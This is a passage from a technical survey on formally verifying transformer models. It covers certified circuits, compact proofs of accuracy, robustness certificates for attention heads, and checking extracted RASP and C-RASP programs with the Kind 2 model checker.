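For example, if the lead is 0.06 and $u_y-u_t=(0.5,-2,0.5)$, the radius is $0.06/3=0.02$. This calculation needs no search because everything after the final vector is linear. The guarantee is modest because it covers only changes made after all of the circuit's attention and feed-forward computation, not changes to the prompt.

Somani first looked for circuits in a trained decoder of GPT-2's size, with softmax replaced by sparsemax and GELU by the piecewise-linear LeakyReLU. Fine-tuning had also removed all 25 normalisation steps, which raised the language-modelling loss by only 0.0087. Each round of the search selected circuits on development prompts, then tested them once on fresh prompts.

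| Round | Development prompts | Quote circuit, fresh prompts | Bracket circuit, fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| B | 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| C | 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The perfect bracket circuit in round C kept all 144 attention heads, so it did very little to narrow down where the computation happens. The quote circuit had only 17 connections but got one prompt wrong, which refutes equivalence.

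Somani then replaced two attention heads with small programs that choose positions based on token identities and positions. This removes the products of queries and keys, which are hard for a solver to handle. Retraining the whole model around the programs failed twice to restore exact agreement. A later attempt succeeded, but deleting both programs did not change the model's choices, so the model was using another route. The model already had that route before the replacement, when deleting the two heads still left 1,256 of 1,280 choices correct.

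The final method freezes every parameter outside the program heads. Deleting the programs therefore removes everything that training changed, so training cannot have created a new bypass. The verified circuit has three connections and runs from the embedding through the first feed-forward network and one program head to the output. All four properties passed on the 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The smallest robustness radius was 0.015 and the median was 0.023. Deleting any connection changed the choice on 640 prompts, exactly half, as expected when the chain is broken and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

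The older route remains, and the complete model still gets 1,256 prompts right without the programs. The circuit is therefore enough for the task, but it is not the model's only way of doing it. Somani calls the verified object "a constructed and calibrated artifact". The preprint does not claim that the original model contains this circuit or that its attention heads implement the program. No circuit at this scale has been verified for brackets.

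### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves a lower bound on a whole model's accuracy over all its inputs. One way to prove such a bound is to run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof has to treat many inputs together, so it requires some knowledge of how the model works.

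"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network. The attention is causal, as in a decoder, but the mask doesn't affect the output, because there is only one layer and the output comes from the last position, which attends to the whole input. The models are in effect tiny encoders with 64 labels.

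Their average accuracy is 99.92%. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

A first saving comes from the architecture. Leave positions aside and fix the last number. Each number $t$ in the input then has an attention weight $w_t$ before normalisation and contributes $c_t$ to the correct answer's lead over some rival. The last number also adds a direct contribution $d$ through the connection that bypasses the head. The lead is

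$$\frac{\sum_j w_{t_j}c_{t_j}}{\sum_j w_{t_j}}+d,$$

which has the same sign as $\sum_j w_{t_j}(c_{t_j}+d)$. This sum has a separate term for each position. The total for the input 50, 10, 30, 20 is therefore the average of the totals for 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20. If the model gets the second and third inputs right, it also gets the first one right.

So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst possible order. This cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. It needs about $2^{25}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $2^{47}$ for running all 16.8 million inputs.

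Shorter proofs have to use the explanation. The matrix of attention scores has one dominant component, which depends on the size of the attended number and is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can compute with that component alone and bound the remainder. Gross and colleagues assign the worst possible values to whatever the explanation leaves out, where an ordinary ablation would use zeros or averages. They call this method a pessimal ablation.

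| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude error bound on the direct contribution | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The averaging step shows how knowing a function's behaviour can tighten a bound. Suppose a proof must find the minimum of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$ but can only handle two variables at a time. Let $y$ be 0 or 1, let $f=10y$, and let $g=-10y$ plus a number between −1 and 1 that depends on $z$. Minimising $f$ and $g$ separately gives a lower bound of $0-11=-11$, although the true minimum is −1. If we know that $g$ hardly depends on $z$, we can first move its average over $z$, $-10y$, to $f$. The separate minima are then 0 and −1, which add up to the true minimum.

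Explanations that matched the model more closely also gave better bounds for proofs of the same length. The guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models whose score matrix was closer to having a single component.

The main obstacle is small errors that nobody can explain. The score matrix is a product of four matrices, each of which also has a dominant component. Approximating all four separately would save more work, but the proof must then assume that the four errors combine in the worst way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless. In practice the errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but the researchers know no shorter way to show this than multiplying the matrices out. They speculate that in many cases no short explanation exists. If so, the problem would get worse in deeper models. They suggest replacing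 worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical errors, but those would no longer be sound.

### Proofs as tests of explanations

Researchers can also use *compact proofs* to grade an explanation, because accurate explanations give tight bounds and simple ones give short proofs (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025). *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied them to a case where earlier researchers disagreed. The networks have one hidden layer and no attention. They take two rearrangements of five objects and output the rearrangement that results from combining them. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

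Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads in that network, and how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this distance, the real network must be right. The idealised network is symmetric, so the verifier needs to run it only once.

One of the earlier explanations gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 trained networks. The new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. Many of the others got 0%. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks deviated from the explanation, for instance because weights that should have been constant varied. The average guarantee for the 55 that fitted it was 91.7%.

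Patching-style experiments had been less informative. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments behind the earlier explanation on a network that could not work that way, and the results still seemed to support that explanation. They also warn that a bound of 0% can come from a clumsy translation of a partly correct explanation into a proof.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to a feed-forward network inside a transformer. Their models add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, with attention fixed at one half for each number. The 512 neurons fall into groups, each with its own frequency $k$, and each neuron has a phase $\phi$. Within a group, the contributions to the score of an answer $c$ approximate an integral:

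$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\bigl(0,\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi)\bigr)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve. The error depends on how evenly the phases are spaced and how steep the curve is, so one can bound it from the weights without running all 3,481 inputs. The bound covers the feed-forward network's output. Because the attention is fixed, the analysis does not address the part of a transformer that is hardest to analyse.

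People wrote all these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck for larger models. It proposes starting from a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes a model's internal vectors with a few active features. The paper leaves constructing a formal compact proof to future work.

### Attention heads and features in pretrained models

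*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of BERT-tiny, a very small pretrained BERT encoder, on movie reviews. It examines whether a head keeps attending most to the same token when every embedding coordinate can change by up to $\varepsilon$.

In the first layer, the score of a rival token minus the score of the top token is a quadratic polynomial in the changes, because scores are products of queries and keys. If $\alpha$ holds the changes, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, then

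$$c+a^\top\alpha+\alpha^\top H\alpha\ \le\ c+\lVert a\rVert_1+\sum_k\max(0,H_{kk})+2\sum_{k<l}\lvert H_{kl}\rvert.$$

If the right-hand side is negative for every rival, the head always attends most to the same token. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the proof doesn't need to include it.

The results for later layers are strong evidence but not proofs. The method approximates the earlier layers by a linear map and has to bound the remaining error. A sound bound exists, but the experiments instead estimate the error from samples and multiply it by 1.5 or 2. The paper calls all its certified results sound, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case. Searches for counterexamples found none in 450 tests.

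The results here also depend on the size of the region. At a radius of 0.002, two of BERT-tiny's heads passed every test, but that radius is at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region includes no change of wording. Over regions that enclosed five paraphrases of a sentence, the certified rate was between 43% and 57% for one head and between 0% and 57% for the other.

The same study compares two GPT-2 heads that earlier researchers had put in the same category within the "John and Mary" circuit. At a radius of 0.0005, one head's top token was certifiably stable on all 60 test prompts and the other's on only one. The heads already differed on unchanged prompts, where they attended to the expected token in 60 and 36 cases respectively, so Zhang and colleagues overstate their case when they say that inspecting single inputs cannot reveal the difference.

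*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies stacking to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, networks that stand in for a layer's vectors or computations so that people can read off a few active features. The verifier bounds the difference between the stand-in and the original layer. In GPT-2, the differences grew in later layers. Loose bounds don't fully explain this, because attacks also found larger differences in those layers.

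Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds reduced the guaranteed difference by about 90%. But only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the input changed. Verifiers also could not carry the input region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region at each layer from the vectors of altered inputs. There is no proof that these regions contain the vectors of every other permitted input.

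*Certified Circuits* (2026) proves that a discovery method would return the same circuit after a limited number of edits to its dataset. It runs the method on random subsets of the dataset and abstains on components whose membership in the circuit is unclear. This addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured, but a stable method can still return the wrong circuit.

### What would carry over to an encoder classifier

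Hadad and colleagues' definitions apply to any network, including an encoder whose components are attention heads and feed-forward networks. The greedy search needs one proof attempt per component. The smaller competition vision transformer has eight components, since each of its two layers has three heads and a feed-forward network. At five minutes per attempt, the search would take at most 40 minutes. BERT-base has 156 components, and each attempt would involve two stacked copies of a model that is already far too large for complete search.

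As with abductive explanations, an "unknown" from the verifier makes the circuit larger but not wrong. Loose bounds could leave almost the whole encoder in the circuit, or even prevent the search from starting. If the circuit is the entire encoder, the true difference between the two copies is 0, but a verifier that bounds each copy separately cannot prove this.

A certified circuit could also save work later, because an engineer could check further properties on the circuit, which is smaller than the encoder. Suppose each of the circuit's scores stays within $\delta$ of the encoder's corresponding score throughout a region. If the circuit's top label leads by more than $2\delta$ everywhere in that region, the encoder gives the same label.

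Somani's radius formula works for any encoder whose last step is linear. For the toy on KV, the final score is $-u-1$, so the radius equals the score, 1.52. But changing the input coordinates by less than 0.26 can make the toy reject. A large radius at the final vector is therefore weak evidence of robustness to input changes. The rest of the recipe alters the model, so an engineer would have to deploy the rebuilt encoder to benefit from the proof.

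The compact proofs come from models that are closest to an encoder in structure, but they require a defined correct answer for every input. Finding the largest of four numbers meets this requirement. Classifying film reviews does not, because nobody can define the correct label for every possible review. The method would suit precise rules, such as the one about keys and values. It also guarantees only average accuracy. With a bound of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an adversary would look for those failures.

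Each of Gross and colleagues' proofs covers inputs of one fixed length. To cover every length, as the toy model's proof does, a proof for a trained encoder would need a fact about the encoder's attention that holds at any length.

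## Verifying a program extracted from the model

The toy encoder accepts exactly the texts that begin with K and end with V. Researchers have begun to extract short rules like this from trained transformers automatically, as programs. Separate tools can then prove properties of a program for inputs of every length. The program serves as a surrogate, a simpler object that an engineer analyses in place of the model. A proof about the surrogate applies to the model only if someone also proves that the two agree.

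### Programs built from attention

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed the programming language RASP to describe what transformer encoders compute. A RASP program turns a sequence into another sequence of the same length, using operations that mirror the parts of a layer:

- Elementwise operations compute something at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does.
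- `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, as attention scores do.
- `aggregate` averages a value over the marked positions, as an attention head does with its weights.

The toy encoder's rule takes three lines:

```
first  = select(indices, 0, ==)
starts = aggregate(first, 1 if tokens == "K" else 0)
accept = (starts == 1) and (tokens == "V")
```

On KKV, every position selects the first token, so `starts` is 1 everywhere. The values of `accept` are false, false and true, and the last value is the answer.

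RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A compiler can therefore work out how many layers and heads a program needs. For example, two layers with three heads in total are enough to check that round and curly brackets each balance.

*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced C-RASP, a variant that combines information across positions only by counting. The expression `#a` is the number of a's up to and including the current position. A program can add counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". It accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position. This program tests for more a's than b's:

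```
Ca  := #a
Cb  := #b
Out := Cb < Ca
```

On the string abbaa it gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | b | a | a |
| Ca | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cb | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Out | true | false | false | false | **true** |

An attention head can do the same with equal weights. If each a has the value 1 and each b has the value −1, the averages at the five positions are 1, 0, −1/3, 0 and 1/5, which are positive exactly where `Out` is true.

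*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) cites a proof that C-RASP recognises the same languages as softmax transformers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. C-RASP cannot test whether a string contains an even number of a's, which transformers also struggle to learn.

### From weights to a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from the trained weights of small GPT-2-style decoders with at most four layers and four heads per layer. The programs are written in D-RASP, which keeps softmax weights instead of plain counts.

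The first step rewrites the whole model. It is exact if a fixed linear map can replace each layer normalisation. Every vector in the model is a sum of contributions that arrived by different routes, and the program has a separate variable for each route. With one layer and one head, the program has 13 lines:

- four for the attention scores, because the query and the key can each come from a token or a position;
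- two for the averages of tokens and positions;
- one for the feed-forward network;
- five that turn these variables into output scores;
- one that adds the scores and applies softmax.

The number of routes multiplies with every layer, so a model with four layers of four heads becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. The paper's formula gives about $6\times10^{32}$ lines for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, as in BERT-base.

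The second step cuts the program down by intervening on the model. Each connection gets a gate, and a closed gate replaces the connection's value with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. Training adjusts all the gates at once, penalizing open gates and changes in the model's output probabilities. Huang and colleagues remove connections in stages, without ever writing out the full program. They start with connections between whole components, then remove individual routes among those that remain, then individual products of queries and keys. Finally, they try to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward networks with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token".

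On the task of finding the most frequent token, the 16-million-line program shrank to three lines. The first averages the tokens with equal weights, which gives their frequencies. The second uses the frequencies as output scores, and the third applies softmax. A one-layer model trained on the same task gave an equivalent program.

The researchers trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task, the table shows the model that generalised best to longer inputs.

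| | Short program recovered | No short program |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% accurate on 101–150 tokens | most frequent token; majority of bits; three interleaved majorities; sorting; counting; copying or reversing distinct tokens; copying with distinct token pairs; nine formal languages, including brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep | five formal languages, including brackets nested up to 3 deep |
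| Less accurate | none | copying with repeated tokens; parity; binary addition; three formal languages |

The five failures at the top right occurred because replacing the model's ordinary layer normalisation with a linear version changed too many answers. Brackets nested three deep are no harder in principle than brackets nested four deep, so whether the method works depends partly on what a particular training run produced. Across ten random seeds, the method recovered a program for sorting every time but for counting only once. It also recovered programs from two interleaved-majority models that did not generalise to long inputs, so the link between generalising and having a short program is not exact.

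Some recovered programs are only partly readable. Library operations replaced 34% of the `select` operations and 19% of the feed-forward networks. The sorting program still contains a trained network, which the researchers interpreted from its output on sample inputs.

To measure agreement, they ran the model and the program on random inputs of up to 150 tokens and calculated the share of inputs on which every relevant prediction matched. They called an extraction successful if this share was at least 90%. The average over all successful models was 95%.

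### Checking a program at every length

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. The verifier translates a program into Lustre, a language for embedded controllers, and checks the result with Kind 2, a Lustre model checker.

Lustre variables are streams with one value per time step, so reading a string one token at a time suits the language well. The count `#a` becomes two equations:

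```
Na = if I = a then 1 else 0;
Ca = Na -> (pre(Ca) + Na);
```

`I` is the current token, `pre` gives the previous value, and the arrow separates the first value from later ones. Lustre streams never end, so the translation adds a marker for the end of the string and checks the property there.

The method can test three relations:

- Inclusion means that one program accepts only strings that another also accepts.
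- Equivalence means that both programs accept the same strings.
- Emptiness means that a program accepts nothing, which is inclusion in a program that rejects everything.

Inclusion is the natural way to check a rule. The toy encoder's behaviour and the key-value rule from the first section are both short C-RASP programs, where `#[1,1] K` is 1 if the previous token is K and 0 otherwise:

```
Start := K and #true = 1        Bad  := K and #[1,1] K = 1
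Toy   := V and #Start = 1       Rule := V and #Bad = 0
```

`Start` is true only at the first token, and only if that token is K. `Bad` is true at a K that follows another K. `Toy` is not included in `Rule`, and the shortest counterexample is KKV. When inclusion fails, Kind 2 returns a counterexample as a stream of tokens, which the tool converts back into a string.

Kind 2 proves properties by induction over time steps, which covers every length at once. For example, to prove that every string with more a's than b's contains an a, it has to show that if the claim holds at one position, it also holds at the next. At first this fails, because the induction step includes impossible states such as $C_a=C_b=-5$. Another a would give $C_a=-4$, which is more than $C_b$ but less than 1. The proof therefore needs the extra fact that counts are never negative. Induction proves this easily, and then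 $C_a>C_b\ge0$ gives $C_a\ge1$. Harder properties need extra facts that are much more difficult to find.

Jiang and colleagues tested inclusion and equivalence on 18 languages, as part of two searches for new programs. In the first, the tool looks for a small program equivalent to a given one. It proposes a candidate by making random local changes, and Kind 2 looks for a string on which the two programs differ. If it finds one, the tool adds that string to its examples and tries again. The search succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages within 300 seconds. The table gives total times over all rounds.

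| Language | Rounds | Search (s) | Kind 2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of a's over b's | 9 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| Balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 | 41.7 |
| $n$ a's, then $n$ b's, then $n$ c's | 22 | 88.7 | 42.4 |
| Brackets nested at most 2 deep | 27 | 63.9 | 90.8 |
| Brackets nested at most 3 or 12 deep | 12 and 22 | no result | no result |

Kind 2 took about two to four seconds per round on average in the successful cases. The third failure was PT-12, the largest of a family of languages that require certain letters to appear in a given order. The second search looks for a program that fits labelled examples and accepts only strings allowed by a partial specification. It succeeded for 11 languages. The published results don't show whether the searches or the checker ran out of time in the failed cases.

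The guarantees also depend on a correct specification program. The paper describes its majority language as the strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the printed program accepts strings with at most as many a's as b's. The printed program for "contains at least one a" counts b's instead of a's. If the experiments used these versions, Kind 2 would have proved equivalence to the wrong languages.

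In these searches, the tool learned programs from labelled strings, without using a trained transformer. The researchers know of no work that extracts C-RASP programs from a trained model.

### When the checker cannot finish

Yang and colleagues prove that emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP, even for programs that nest one count inside another only once. Inclusion and equivalence are therefore undecidable too, so no checker can settle these questions for every C-RASP program.

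The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem again, but C-RASP cannot multiply two counts. The input therefore has to spell out each multiplication as repeated addition. For $3\times2=6$, one such string is

$$\texttt{xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY}$$

where the spaces are only for readability. The number of x's is 3, the number of y's is 2, and the number of z's is 6. At each y, the program checks that there have been exactly as many more z's than Z's as there are x's. At each Y, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's are equal. All blocks must then have the same length as the run of x's, so the number of z's is the product. Joining several such strings gives a program that accepts something exactly when a polynomial equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers.

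For some programs, Kind 2 will search forever without finding a counterexample or a proof. If it times out, the property could be false, true but difficult to prove, or beyond Kind 2's methods.

The problem becomes decidable if programs may only add counts and compare the total with a constant. If such a program accepts any string, it accepts one of at most exponential length. This fragment corresponds to transformers that also round inside attention. It cannot express "more a's than b's" for strings of every length, because it can count only up to a fixed limit. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that the fragment is as expressive as full C-RASP on strings of bounded length. For strings of up to 100 tokens, for example, a program can list every possible number of b's and require a larger number of a's in each case.

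### From the program back to the model

The toy encoder gives the same answers as the rule "accept if the last two tokens are K and V" on all six texts of up to two tokens. If an engineer extracted that rule, a checker could prove that the rule accepts only texts ending in KV, whatever their length. But the encoder accepts KVV, so the same claim about the encoder is false.

Let $M$ be the set of texts the model accepts, $P$ the set the program accepts, and $S$ the set the specification allows. Kind 2 can prove $P\subseteq S$. Concluding that $M\subseteq S$ also requires $M\subseteq P$. The program and the model need not be equivalent, because the program may accept extra texts as long as they satisfy the specification. But $M\subseteq P$ is a claim about the transformer on every input, and proving it can be as hard as the original problem. For example, if $P$ is empty, proving $M\subseteq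 P$ means proving that the model accepts no text.

A program that matches the model on 90% of the 1,048,576 binary strings of length 20 still differs from it on more than 100,000. If the program satisfies the rule on every input, a 90% match on random inputs means that the model breaks the rule on at most about 10% of them. But an engineer could estimate that rate directly by testing the model against the rule on the same inputs, without extracting a program.

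A perfect score on a sample does not rule out errors on other strings. For brackets nested at most two deep, Jiang and colleagues' search found a program that classified all of the roughly 200 held-out strings correctly but misclassified about two of the 800 training strings. One of Huang and colleagues' models scored perfectly on the language of strings in which only 2's follow the last 0. C-RASP cannot express this language, which suggests that the model fails on strings that random tests rarely include. The researchers acknowledge that they did not build a harder test set for this language.

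The two tools also can't be used together yet, because D-RASP programs contain softmax weights and trained matrices, while the translation to Lustre accepts only counts and comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs define the same functions as C-RASP if they round every result to a fixed width, use no position variable, and restrict their parameters to logarithms of positive rational numbers or minus infinity. The proof creates a separate C-RASP predicate for each possible value of each coordinate, so a three-line D-RASP program could become very long.

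### Closing the gap

If a program is an exact translation of the model, anything proved about the program also holds for the model. Huang and colleagues' first step is exact if the normalisation is linear, but their second step discards parts of the program, so its agreement with the model is only measured. Yang and colleagues describe an exact translation of fixed-precision transformers into temporal logic, but the resulting formulas are exponentially large.

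If the set of inputs is small enough, an engineer can run both the model and the program on every input. There are about 2.1 million strings of up to 20 tokens over two letters, which would take 35 minutes at 1,000 strings per second. Strings of up to 50 tokens would take about 71,000 years at the same rate. If an encoder has no position embeddings or masks, and arithmetic is exact, only how many times each token appears matters. Two-letter strings of up to 150 tokens then reduce to 11,475 cases, which take about 11 seconds. But anyone who can run the model on every input can also check the rule directly on the model, so the program is mainly useful for understanding the model and checking further rules later.

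For a continuous region of embeddings, a verifier can bound the distance between the program's scores and the model's. The stacking method that Hadad and colleagues used for circuits would also work here. The program must be converted into a network the verifier can handle, and the verifier must bound the program and the model together. The labels then agree wherever the program's top score exceeds its second-highest by more than twice the certified distance.

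This works less well on long texts. Suppose the scores in the majority program are the frequencies of a and b, and the certified distance is 0.05. In a string of 9 tokens, the smallest possible lead is $1/9\approx0.11$, which is enough because it is more than twice the certified distance. With 11 tokens it is $1/11\approx0.09$, which is too small. Each proof also covers only one length and one region. Huang and colleagues do not certify such a distance for their programs.

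The third option is to deploy the program and discard the model. Kind 2's proof then applies to the program that makes the decisions, provided the software runs it correctly. However, the program may be less accurate than the model, and many tasks may have no short program. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to one, because its training data are so varied. The same concern applies to an encoder that labels film reviews.

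Jiang and colleagues report that their search finds programs faster than they could train transformers, and that the programs are often more accurate. For the language of strings consisting only of a's, their program was perfect on strings of up to 100 tokens, while their transformer was 84.7% accurate on strings of 101 to 150 tokens. But Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer that was perfect on the same kind of language at those longer lengths, so the comparison depends on how one trains the transformer.

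Restricting a transformer before training can make its conversion into a program exact. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) describes Transformer Programs, which are trained by gradient descent under constraints that allow them to be converted automatically into readable code. They are not designed to yield programs that work across input sizes. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), such models also have difficulty handling long inputs and finding short programs.

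An engineer who needs a transformer can also compile a verified program into weights. Tracr, described in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), compiles RASP programs. It uses lookup tables for functions with finitely many inputs and approximates continuous functions to a chosen accuracy. A proof about the compiled model would therefore have to account for the approximation error.

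### Programs for encoders without a mask

RASP began as a language for encoders, but most of the newer work assumes a causal mask. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes that the mask significantly changes how one writes RASP programs. Huang and colleagues study only masked decoders, and C-RASP counts only over positions up to and including the current one.

The mask makes no difference to a one-layer classifier that reads its answer from the last position, as in Gross and colleagues' models, but it does matter with two layers. Suppose an encoder's first layer finds the most frequent token in the text, and its second layer counts how often that token appears in the first half. Without a mask, the overall frequencies are available at every position. In the string aabbbb, an unmasked model therefore has the information at the second position that b is more frequent, while a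 masked model has access only to the a's there.

The first step of decompilation should also work for encoders, because splitting a sum into routes doesn't depend on which positions a head can see. Checking the program has to change, because Kind 2 reads the string from left to right. One possible solution is to supply the total counts as extra inputs at the start and require the property to hold only if those totals are correct at the end of the string. Kind 2 would then have to consider every possible set of totals, and each further layer of counting would need its own totals.
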